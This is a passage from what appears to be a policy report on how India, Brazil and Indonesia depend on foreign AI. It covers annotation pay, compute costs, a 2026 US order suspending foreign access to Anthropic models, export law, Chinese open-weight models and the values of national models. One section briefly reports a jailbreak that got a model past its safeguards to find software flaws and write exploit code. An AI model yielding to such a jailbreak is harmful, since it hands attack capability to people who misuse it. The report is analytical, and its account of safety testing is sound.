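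Much of the $12.50 went to Sama's overheads and margin, so the buyer's price was not the only reason for low pay. Karya, an Indian nonprofit that collects speech and text in local languages, told *Time* the same year that it paid at least $5 an hour, far above the Indian minimum wage, and paid workers again when it resold their data. Karya is small, but its example suggests that intermediaries could afford to pay more.

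Kenya has little power to insist on better terms. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work there with almost no notice, and its workers lost their income. Kenya was clearly the more dependent side in this case by Hirschman's test, because Scale AI could find other annotators far more easily than the annotators could find another buyer.

### Who gains when AI gets cheaper?

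AI of a given quality has become cheaper relative to what poor countries export, the opposite of what Prebisch feared would happen with rich countries' products. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. (A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word.) A worker paid $2 for an hour of labeling could buy 100,000 tokens at the 2022 price and nearly 29 million at the 2024 price.

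Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* that India spends too much of the mission's budget on compute, which takes over 40%, and too little on data in Indian languages. He reasons that compute prices are falling and will keep falling without India's help, while nobody else will collect the data. The argument is strong for a country that mainly wants to use AI, but weaker for one that wants to train its own models near the frontier, because the compute needed to train them has grown.

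Singer's later argument still holds despite the fall in prices. Older capabilities are now cheap, but the few companies that have the newest ones still charge a premium for them. New models also use far more tokens on long tasks, so bills can rise even as the price per token falls. ITPro has reported that 89% of enterprises scaled back AI deployments because of token costs. Hindi or Indonesian text often needs more tokens than the same text in English, so users of those languages pay more for the same answer.

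Falling prices also hurt anyone who sells compute, as India's cloud companies now hope to do abroad. Their chips lose value each year as newer ones do the same work for less money. In its latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the Indian government has taken on much of this risk by promising in advance to buy five years of chip time. An official gave Business Standard example rates of 57 rupees an hour for an older Intel chip and 168 for an AMD one. If the government pays such rates for every hour of the five years, it will spend between 25 and 74 billion rupees, or from a quarter to 70% of the mission's budget, on chips that will be well out of date by the end.

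## Who decides whether they can use the most capable models?

Developers keep their best models on their own servers, so a country that owns chips still cannot run those models on them. In June 2026 the US government overruled one developer, Anthropic, and barred all foreigners from using the company's newest models for 18 days.

### The June order

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that defend software against attack. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable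 way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the order ended, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere.

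On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Programmers in Bengaluru and Recife got back a slightly more restrictive model, and their governments had no part in the negotiations.

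The direct harm was small because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. The episode is more useful as evidence of who holds the power. India accounts for 5.8% of the use of Anthropic's Claude.ai, second only to the United States, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. In Hirschman's terms, Anthropic had something to lose, which is one reason it objected in public. But the Commerce Department, which had no Indian revenue to lose, made the decision.

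The order's clumsiness may also have helped foreign users, because American customers lost the models too, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider identifying which of their users are foreign nationals. If AI developers learn to do this, a later order could cut off foreigners alone.

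### A doubtful legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. It has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for excluding Brazilians and Indians. The second is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

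It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet exports anything. A user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights. The department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside its export rules and said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on a huge number of its answers (distillation). The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt that version.

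One company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the point. The order's legal weakness does little to help other governments, because the order took effect within hours and a lawsuit takes months. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The State Department, which manages relations with India, therefore need not have agreed. Kessler added that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

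### From limiting chips to limiting models

Before 2026, US export controls mostly covered hardware. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 close allies and capped exports of advanced chips to most other countries. Brazil, India and Indonesia were each limited to roughly 50,000 leading chips through 2027, somewhat more than the IndiaAI Mission has signed up since. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and said the rule had stifled American innovation. The rule would also have created a formal export category for the weights of advanced models. Because of the repeal, the Commerce Department lacked that category when it wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later.

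The new administration preferred to sell American AI abroad, and in July 2025 it set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order. Under the program, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and applications. Later that year Washington launched Pax Silica, an agreement with selected countries on supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals, and said members would get priority access to American technology.

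On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organizations. ORF Middle East, part of the Observer Research Foundation, reports that the White House blocked a plan to expand the group from about 50 organizations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power.

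By early June, Anthropic was widening access to Mythos Preview. It said it would add about 150 organizations, and it offered access to the European Union after weeks of talks. NDTV Profit, an Indian business channel, reported that India had also been granted access. The order of 12 June followed within days, and the EU lost the access it had just gained, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

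Since July the public versions of the best models have been on sale worldwide again, while the versions with fewer safeguards go to organizations the developer has vetted. A US executive order of 2 June asks developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and to work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Compliance is voluntary, although Kessler's remark suggests that a company that declined might face consequences. OpenAI reportedly limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

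Authorities in seven Latin American countries were still having trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos in September, according to Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). Only American and European authorities had access to it or to Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent program. Two Brazilian officials said Anthropic had told them admission depended on its senior management. Brazil's consulate in San Francisco also made no progress. OpenAI believes the US government should lead this kind of cooperation.

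Exclusion matters even to a country that does not want to attack anyone. Engineers who had used the restricted models told Folha that they find flaws up to ten times faster. Everyone benefits when Microsoft or Google repairs a flaw in a common product, but attackers can also learn from the repair where the flaw was and work out how to exploit it within days or even hours. Organizations that are slow to install updates are therefore in more danger than before. Project Glasswing's participants are also unlikely to check software that the Brazilian government wrote for itself.

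### India, Brazil and Indonesia respond

India reacted most strongly to the order, and had begun to worry before it. On 23 April Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called an emergency meeting with the central bank, the national payments company and the government's cybersecurity team, and told banks to share information about threats as they appeared. After 12 June the debate turned to self-reliance. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year. The IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget is about a fifth of that yearly amount.

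The Indian government's response was more modest. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said India still wanted to join Glasswing but could not wait, and was testing critical code with other models that were 60–70% as capable as Mythos. Gupta (2026) quotes this figure in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* without saying how the ministry measured it. Officials also used the episode to argue for faster work on domestic models. Gupta reported in July that Washington was keeping its restrictions on Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic says the controls on both models had ended. This disagreement hardly matters in practice, because Anthropic consults the US government before adding foreign partners.

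In Brazil the complaint was mainly about being left out of Mythos altogether, rather than about the 18 days. Days after the April release, Coutinho (2026) argued in *Soberania Cognitiva*, an essay on a Brazilian defense site, that Brazil was giving up billions of reais in tax so that foreign companies could use Brazilian electricity to strengthen other nations. She wanted the government to ask for safeguards while it still could. In August, President Lula told a meeting on digital sovereignty that Brazil was not trying to compete with China or the United States (Abrão 2026, *Lula defende soberania digital*). He spoke mainly of ministries that hoard data, specialists who move abroad and the need for AI in Portuguese. At the United Nations in September, he called for rules on AI and criticized "techno-oligarchs".

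Indonesia's government does not seem to have taken a public position on the order. The Jakarta Post (2026) covered it on 13 June as an escalation of American efforts to hold back foreign adversaries, although the order shut out Indonesians too.

### The Chinese alternative

Open-weight models are the obvious substitute, since the US government cannot switch off a downloaded copy, and most of the strong ones are Chinese. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which anyone may use and modify under its license, at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, according to ORF Middle East.

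How much an eight-month lag matters depends on the task. ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open models are already good enough for most business tasks, so buyers choose on price. The lag is more serious in cyber defense, because the attacker may have a newer model than the defender.

Chinese models are popular with programmers. Their share of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, an online marketplace that passes requests to many different models, rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April 2026. This is only limited evidence of independence in middle-income countries, because the figure covers customers everywhere, those customers can still lose access to models that others host, and two of the most popular Chinese models for coding were free at the time. Gupta reports that companies in India are increasingly evaluating Qwen, from Alibaba, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, though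 this doesn't mean they rely on them. They could run both models on machines in India and adapt them to their needs.

Companies that do switch will still depend on others. A downloaded copy never expires, but it falls behind as newer models come out, and its developer decides whether to publish the next one. The Chinese government could also overrule a company's decision to publish weights. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore.

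The copy also needs chips, which the US government can restrict, and somewhere to run. Capital Digital's *Soberania digital*, a Brazilian news report from November 2026, found that public services in Brazil still rely on Amazon, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Huawei. Some contracts do not make clear who controls the technology or who can see strategic information. A Chinese model on Amazon's servers in São Paulo would depend on companies from both the United States and China.

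Finally, an open-weight model reflects its developer's choices. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not publish their training data or full post-training methods, so a buyer cannot easily tell what biases or hidden weaknesses a model has. ORF Middle East concludes that buyers are choosing between two kinds of dependence. That is fair, but the two are not equal, because only a buyer with a copy of the weights can keep the model and retrain it.

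### Buying access with guarantees

Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should import frontier AI from the United States, under long-term agreements between governments and developers. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, distinguishes three risks, each with its own remedy:

1. **The supplier raises prices or offers a worse service.** Buyers can protect themselves with software that lets them swap one company's model for another's.
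2. **The supplier rations access because computing power is short.** It helps to buy from several providers that run models in different countries.
3. **The exporter cuts the buyer off.** Nobody can remove this risk entirely, but a state can keep secure data centers for its most sensitive uses and maintain a weaker model, its own or an ally's, as a fallback.

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that being a large market will not secure access by itself, because each additional user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips, unlike an additional user of Microsoft Word. A country has to offer something else, and Leicht suggests cheap electricity for American data centers in return for a contractual guarantee of access. If the company broke its promise, the host country could cut off the data center's power. If Washington forced the company to break it, Washington would face lobbying from angry American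 firms.

American firms are short of computing power and need India's data centers, so India is in a stronger position than Leicht's version implies. But India has already granted its tax break without obtaining a guarantee, and asking for one now will be harder. A promise from Amazon or Microsoft to supply Anthropic's models would also depend on Anthropic, and no private contract binds the Commerce Department. The June order overrode every agreement Anthropic had with its customers.

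Latin America provides the clearest evidence against relying on alignment with the United States. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador all joined Pax Silica, but in September none of them had access to Mythos or Daybreak. Neither did Brazil, Mexico or Colombia, the other countries in Folha's seven. Nikhil Narendran, an Indian lawyer, told Gupta that India should reject access that depends on Washington's discretion and demand the same treatment as allies, or at least published criteria. Those terms would be better than what Pax Silica's Latin American members have, if the United States agreed to them.

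### Keeping a way out

ORF Middle East advises against choosing between American and Chinese AI, and recommends making sure that any choice can be reversed. In June this would have worked well for ordinary business, because a company whose software could call several models would have lost little by moving to an older Claude model, GPT-5.5 or an open model. India could also run open models on the IndiaAI Mission's idle chips. That would be harder for Brazil's public services, which rely heavily on foreign clouds.

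An alternative supplier can be valuable in negotiations even if nobody switches to it. Qwen or GLM could serve as that alternative in talks with an American developer, as Indian generics did in Brazil's talks with drug companies. Experts told Gupta that companies that leave an American model are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to test the new system, retrain staff and get regulatory approval again. If Indian companies left, Anthropic would therefore lose more than a few weeks of sales. The expense of switching also discourages those companies from leaving.

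The threat to switch to Chinese open models is weaker for the most restricted capabilities, because no open model matches Mythos. It may also provoke the United States. ORF Middle East expects American trade and security agencies to treat heavy use of Chinese models much as they treated Huawei's telecoms equipment, possibly with further export controls. An Indian company that kept using a Chinese model could then lose its supply of Nvidia chips.

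### Acting together

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the order, proposes that excluded states work together instead. They would strengthen the existing network of government AI safety bodies, which includes Kenya as well as the EU, the UK and Japan, so it can share threat information and send help across borders. They would also negotiate as a bloc with the AI companies, which need customers' trust and want to avoid a general crisis. Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host emergency channels for use when the US and China are not talking.

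European experience offers some support. The EU negotiated as a bloc and was offered Mythos. It lost the offer in June, but its cybersecurity agency had joined the program by September, after more than two months of work to meet Anthropic's security standards. However, the EU already has common institutions, a rich market and its own AI law. Latin American governments shared none of these. Their officials discussed their experiences at a conference in Cancún after failing to get access.

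The June order did not distinguish between rich and poor countries. Germans lost Fable 5 along with Indians, which also supports Lall's objection. Access afterwards was less equal, but income alone does not explain it, because Chile and Costa Rica are high-income countries and were still shut out. Close ties with Washington and a public agency able to meet a developer's security standards probably mattered more.

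Selective access also gives the excluded states reasons not to cooperate. In June the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for certain countries, and a German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, according to Fortune. That proposal included no middle-income country. India is seeking admission to Glasswing for itself, much as Wallerstein would have expected of a semi-peripheral country.

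## Do models built in India, Indonesia and Brazil carry different values?

After the June order, Indian officials argued for faster work on domestic models, mainly as a fallback in case foreign ones became unavailable again. Supporters of these models also expect them to reflect the country's own culture. But a model can be safe from a foreign cutoff and still answer moral and political questions much as an American model would. The most detailed tests, which cover Indian models, suggest that this usually happens.

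### Three routes to a national model

Developers outside the United States and China have made their models in three ways:

- **Training from scratch:** the developer chooses all the text, and the model learns from nothing. No foreign model is involved, though much of the text is still foreign.
- **Continued training:** the developer takes a foreign open-weight model and has it learn to predict a large amount of additional local text.
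- **Tuning:** the developer changes only how a foreign model responds, using sample answers or rewards. This is post-training applied to somebody else's model, and it costs the least.

| Model | Maker | Largest version, in parameters | Route | Main local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M (2025) | Sarvam, India | 24 billion | Tuning of Mistral Small 3.1, a French model | Hindi and nine other Indian languages |
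| Sarvam-105B (2026) | Sarvam, India | 105 billion | From scratch | Hindi and other major Indian languages |
| Param (2025–26) | BharatGen, India | 17 billion | From scratch | Hindi, later all 22 official languages |
| Sahabat-AI (2024–25) | Indosat and GoTo, Indonesia | 70 billion | Continued training of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese |
| SEA-LION (since 2023) | AI Singapore | 70 billion | First from scratch, later on foreign bases | Eleven languages used in Southeast Asia |
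| Latam-GPT (2026) | CENIA, Chile, with partners across the region | 70 billion | Continued training of Llama 3.1 | Spanish and Portuguese |
| Sabiá (2023) | Maritaca AI, Brazil | 65 billion | Continued training of Llama | Portuguese |
| Tucano (2024) | Brazilian researchers in Germany | 2.4 billion | From scratch | Portuguese |

The history of SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asia, shows how strongly developers are drawn to foreign base models. AI Singapore, a government program, trained the first version itself, then moved to Llama and Gemma. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals* (2026), a comparison of regional models, includes a newer version, Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5, which is built on a Chinese model. Sahabat-AI grew out of SEA-LION. Indonesia's communications ministry backed the project and the Indian company Tech Mahindra helped develop it, according to Modern Diplomacy's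 *Beyond the Superpowers*.

Budgets vary even more than model sizes. Latam-GPT reportedly cost about $550,000, while Singapore set aside S$70 million for the program behind SEA-LION. India's science ministry gave BharatGen, a university consortium led by IIT Bombay, 2.35 billion rupees before the IndiaAI Mission added support. Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). HCLTech, an IT services company, provided $150 million of this.

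Training a mid-sized model from scratch is now within reach of such companies. In July Sarvam announced models of 7 and 70 billion parameters that had learned from 2 trillion tokens of text, according to *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives 8.4 × 10^23 for the larger model, if it uses all its parameters for every token. That is less than 1% of California's frontier threshold, and the 4,096 chips that Sarvam received from the government could do it in about six days at 40% utilisation. Sarvam is now planning a model of more than a trillion parameters, according to Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. The company says that its upgraded 105-billion-parameter model performs about as well on benchmarks as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite,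 one of Google's small, cheap models, as Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, reports.

These projects have succeeded most clearly at language ability. SEA-LION's supporters say it handles Indonesian languages better than leading corporate models. Maritaca reported in 2023 that continued training on Portuguese, using at most 3% of the computing used for the original model, produced large gains on 14 Portuguese tests. Most of the improvement came from knowledge about Brazil, not from better grammar. Maritaca was testing its own product, but the result is plausible because several of the tests came from Brazilian exams that a model trained mostly on English would have seen little about.

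### What Indian training changed

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones on 94 opinion questions where Indians and Americans clearly disagree. For each question, they subtracted a model's similarity to American opinion from its similarity to Indian opinion, then divided the result by one minus the similarity between the two countries. The divisor is the furthest a model can lean either way, so scores run from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). For example, if the two countries have a similarity of 0.5 and a model's similarity is 0.45 to India and 0.56 to the United States, its score is −0.11 / 0.5, or −0.22.

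Sarvam-M averaged −0.22, further toward the United States than Mistral, the French model it came from. Krutrim-2, from another Indian company, and Nanda, a Hindi model developed in Abu Dhabi, also leaned significantly toward American opinion. The other three were close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues count that as a failure for a model meant for Indians, but the scores may have more to do with how weak these three models are, because a model that answers almost at random will also be about equally similar to both countries. Without special prompting, all six Indian models were further from India on the World Values Survey's cultural map than the United States was.

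Models built by all three routes did poorly. Sarvam-M is a tuned model, Airavata and Gajendra came from a version of Llama 2 that Sarvam had trained further on Hindi, and Krutrim-2 seems to have been built from scratch by an Indian company. Krutrim-2 still leaned strongly toward American opinion, which matters for the fourth prediction, that imported systems carry their makers' priorities. If an Indian company's own model has the same lean, some of the cause must lie in the available training text, or in habits that developers everywhere share, rather than in who owns the model.

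Indian training didn't reliably add local knowledge either. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Indian customs fell from 57% for Llama 2 to 45% for Gajendra, and from 81% for Mistral to 79% for Sarvam-M. Only one of the four models with a known base improved, from 50% to 53%. The largest drop was on questions about etiquette, where Mistral scored 61% and Sarvam-M 35%. For example, Mistral correctly answered that passing the salt with the left hand is rude in India, while Sarvam-M answered that it is acceptable. But there were only 29 Indian etiquette questions, so the drop amounts to seven or eight of them.

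Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short essays, some without help and some with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. When people wrote about food or public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey. One participant chose India's Independence Day as a favorite festival, and the model suggested a barbecue. Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions remained clichés, such as "spices that tell a story".

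Agarwal and colleagues favor a shortage of Indian text as the explanation. The makers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English question-and-answer sets into Hindi, so the models learned to express largely American material in Hindi. This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment did not vary the data to test it. The experiment also included no model above 24 billion parameters except GPT-4o. The newer Sarvam-105B could do better, especially if Sarvam used more text written by Indians.

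### Does a tuned model keep its base model's leanings?

Sarvam-M shows that tuning can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to the views of the people it is built for. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that tuning significantly changed models' scores on a political quiz, and that the choice among the study's tuning materials made no difference to this effect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers tuned models to favour sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. The models' answers about guns and abortion also changed, in no consistent partisan direction, and some of their answers became incoherent. A change from the base model's answers therefore does not prove that a developer has added national values.

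The clearest evidence of inherited values comes from Chinese models. Research summarized in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's R1 avoids many questions that are sensitive for the Chinese government, in several languages, and that smaller models trained on its answers do the same. The behavior is in the weights, so hosting the model in Mumbai does not remove it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies may unknowingly pass it on in their own products.

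Chinese models differ in how much they do this. In *R1dacted* (2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 sensitive prompts. That count leaves out evasive or slanted answers, which are harder to detect. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while most of the other eight models took the opposite side.

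Some attempts to train models on local values have worked. *NileChat* (2025) describes a model for Egypt and Morocco whose answers matched local survey results more closely than its baseline's on most topics. Its developers had another AI model write the training text by playing members of the two communities, so it partly learned that model's idea of Egyptians and Moroccans. *LKValues* (2026) tuned Qwen and Aya, another open-weight model, on Sri Lankan values. It concludes that such tuning requires culturally specific examples, general material in Sinhala, and settings adjusted for each model. Both projects explicitly targeted values, whereas the Indian models that Agarwal's team tested were mostly designed for language.

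A better experiment could show how much Sahabat-AI or Latam-GPT inherits from its base model. It would compare four models: the original Llama, the national version, the same Llama trained on an equal amount of text from an unrelated country, and a foreign model of similar ability with a different base. Researchers would ask all four questions from recent national surveys and request advice on everyday problems. They would then measure each model's errors, meaning how far and in which direction its answers differ from local opinion on each question. If the national model's errors resembled Llama's much more than the foreign model's, it would have inherited them from Llama. If all four made the same errors, the more likely cause would be the web text they share. Krutrim-2's result makes this second outcome quite possible.

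### Whose values would a national model have?

Even a perfect match with Indian survey answers would not settle what an Indian model should say. One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of respondents called it very or somewhat good and 17% very bad, while 63% of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M chose "very bad" 98% of the time, which counts as an American lean. But India's constitution also rules out military government, so the answer consistent with the constitution scores badly. A developer has to choose between matching the survey and following the constitution, and few Indian officials would want the model to match the survey.

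Governments sometimes want a model to follow their own position. Yew and colleagues describe how GPT-4 said that ownership of the Dokdo islands was disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicted the South Korean government's position and encouraged work on Korean models. The tests with Indonesia's Pancasila principles suggested that state doctrine can also differ from what citizens think.

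Religion raises the same problem. When Indians wrote about their favorite festival, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o usually suggested Christmas. Diwali is a better guess for an Indian, but about one Indian in seven is Muslim, and a model that treats Diwali as the normal festival replaces an American default with a Hindu one.

Caste bias is the clearest example of why a locally built model is not necessarily fair. Foreign models certainly have this bias. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes Gemini's stories about a successful Indian entrepreneur. When her surname was Kamble, which is common among Dalits (the people at the bottom of the caste order), she founded a sustainable packaging company. When it was Sharma, which is usually Brahmin, she ran a health-technology company backed by venture capital.

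A domestic model can learn the same prejudice from Indian text. *Sima AIunty* (2026) asked models, including the small Indian model BharatGPT, to judge marriage matches as a member of a traditional family of a stated caste. BharatGPT's scores varied with the caste of the person judging. Telling the models to ignore caste reduced Llama's preference for same-caste matches but left a ranking by closeness of caste, which the researchers think came from the training text. Because the prompt asked for a traditional viewpoint, some of the bias may have been accurate role-play. Here, a model that faithfully reflected Indian society would do harm, and Dalit users might prefer a foreign developer's rules to their neighbors' opinions.

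*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) found that six open models gave more biased answers in Indian languages than in English, with Bengali the worst. A company that adds languages to a foreign model may therefore extend the model's abilities further than its safeguards. Low bias scores can also be misleading. In *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about groups in Goa, no model showed much bias in Konkani, the local language. IndicBERTv2, an Indian model, understood Konkani best and had the lowest bias score (49.2%, where 50% is chance), possibly because it had not learned the stereotypes.

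Regional differences are also political. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that India's central government controls AI infrastructure and policy, while state governments and regional institutions have much of the say over language and culture. According to Sarvam AI, Maharashtra has already chosen the company's assistant Indus, which works in Marathi and 21 other languages, and about 2,500 state officials will use it.

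The evidence from Brazil is thinner. In Nogueira's test, Maritaca's larger model mostly sided with whoever was arguing, which is hard to call a national position.

### India's preference for Indian models

The IndiaAI Mission has approved 20 models from 12 startups. Those already released include Sarvam's and BharatGen's models, Soket's EKA-1, ZenteiQ's Dhir models and Varya, which generates video. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that officials wanted critical sectors such as defense and aerospace to favor these models, and might ask some central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models altogether. One official said that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not say how this was measured.

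For a military network that must keep working in a crisis, this policy makes sense even if the models are weaker. It does little to shape the models' values, because its reported aim is security of supply. The policy also depends on which models count as Indian. An analysis of 55 central-government documents found no definition of AI sovereignty, according to IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026). Sarvam-M, which is built on a French model, could count as Indian or not depending on the definition.

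The question became a public dispute within days. On 17 November, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, had warned against dependence on foreign AI models. The same week, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs on Indian servers and sells access to Sarvam's own model and to Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes the angry reaction. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), the government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and the company said the service ran on chips bought with private money.

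Sarvam's decision to host foreign models in India is easier to defend on supply than on values. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy that runs in India, and customers want models better than Sarvam's own. But Indian hosting does not change how DeepSeek answers a question about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. The decision also bears on the third prediction, that domestic groups that gain from dependence defend it. Sarvam now earns money from foreign models as well as competing with them, so it has a reason to oppose a rule against them, though it has not campaigned against one so far.

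Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame government policy more than the company. They cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of the mission's computing subsidies, in which model builders received 83% and researchers, students and fellows 0.8%. Spending on a few large models would be easier to justify if more of the subsidies went to independent researchers who could test those models for caste or regional bias.

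### Sovereignty as a product

Foreign companies also sell "sovereign" data centers, clouds and language models that promise national control. Yew and colleagues argue that this lets the vendors define sovereignty. They compare these deals with twentieth-century oil concessions, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in Middle Eastern countries. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, because oil companies bought something from their hosts, while AI companies sell to them. Even so, a vendor may gain data, customers and influence over standards from the deal. They recommend that governments measure how much technology vendors transfer.

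The supercomputer that the Emirati company G42 agreed in February 2026 to set up in India is an example of such a deal. According to Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, the funding is Emirati, the American company Cerebras supplies the chips, and Indian rules require the data to stay in the country. Joshi considers this a reasonable compromise, since complete independence is unrealistic for most countries. India gains computing power and legal authority over the data, but it would still depend on others for the next generation of chips.

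Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consulting company Accenture, try to put sovereignty into a formula. Their index is

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

where D, C, M and N are a country's control, from 0 to 1, over data, computing, models and norms (its languages, values and priorities), and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.7 on everything gets 0.7. So does one that scores 0.9 on data, computing and models but only 0.1 on norms. The formula therefore allows a country to buy its way to a high score with a model whose values are almost entirely foreign, unless the government gives norms a large weight.

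The experts at the roundtable covered by IANS preferred to ask whether India could operate, audit, maintain and, if necessary, replace a system. These are sensible tests for a power grid or a payments network, and a well-run copy of DeepSeek on Indian servers could pass most of them. For the government to learn anything about the model's values, an audit would have to cover its answers on caste, religion and borders as well as its security.

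## What do their AI rules require, and of whom?

A government can pass laws about frontier models without owning one, but a law usually has to bind the company that trains a model to change how that model behaves. Most AI rules in force in middle-income countries bind others, such as courts that use chatbots or websites that host fake videos.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The most detailed comparison of these rules is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. They searched the gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites of nineteen jurisdictions and the European Union, and kept 101 documents that either define general-purpose AI or respond to its particular risks. They split the documents into 382 provisions and recorded what each one requires, whom it addresses, and whether it is hard law, which regulators or courts can enforce, or soft law, which is not binding. The AI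 model Claude proposed most of the entries, and the researchers checked each one against the original text. They also recorded when a full search found nothing, so a gap in their data usually means that they searched and found no relevant provision.

Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are binding, and more than half of those are from the EU (26) and Brazil (18). Of the 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI systems, only six (4%) are binding. The study's summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to test their models, but the study itself finds one in South Korea's Framework Act of 2025. South Korea is a high-income country, so the claim still holds for all six middle-income countries in the sample.

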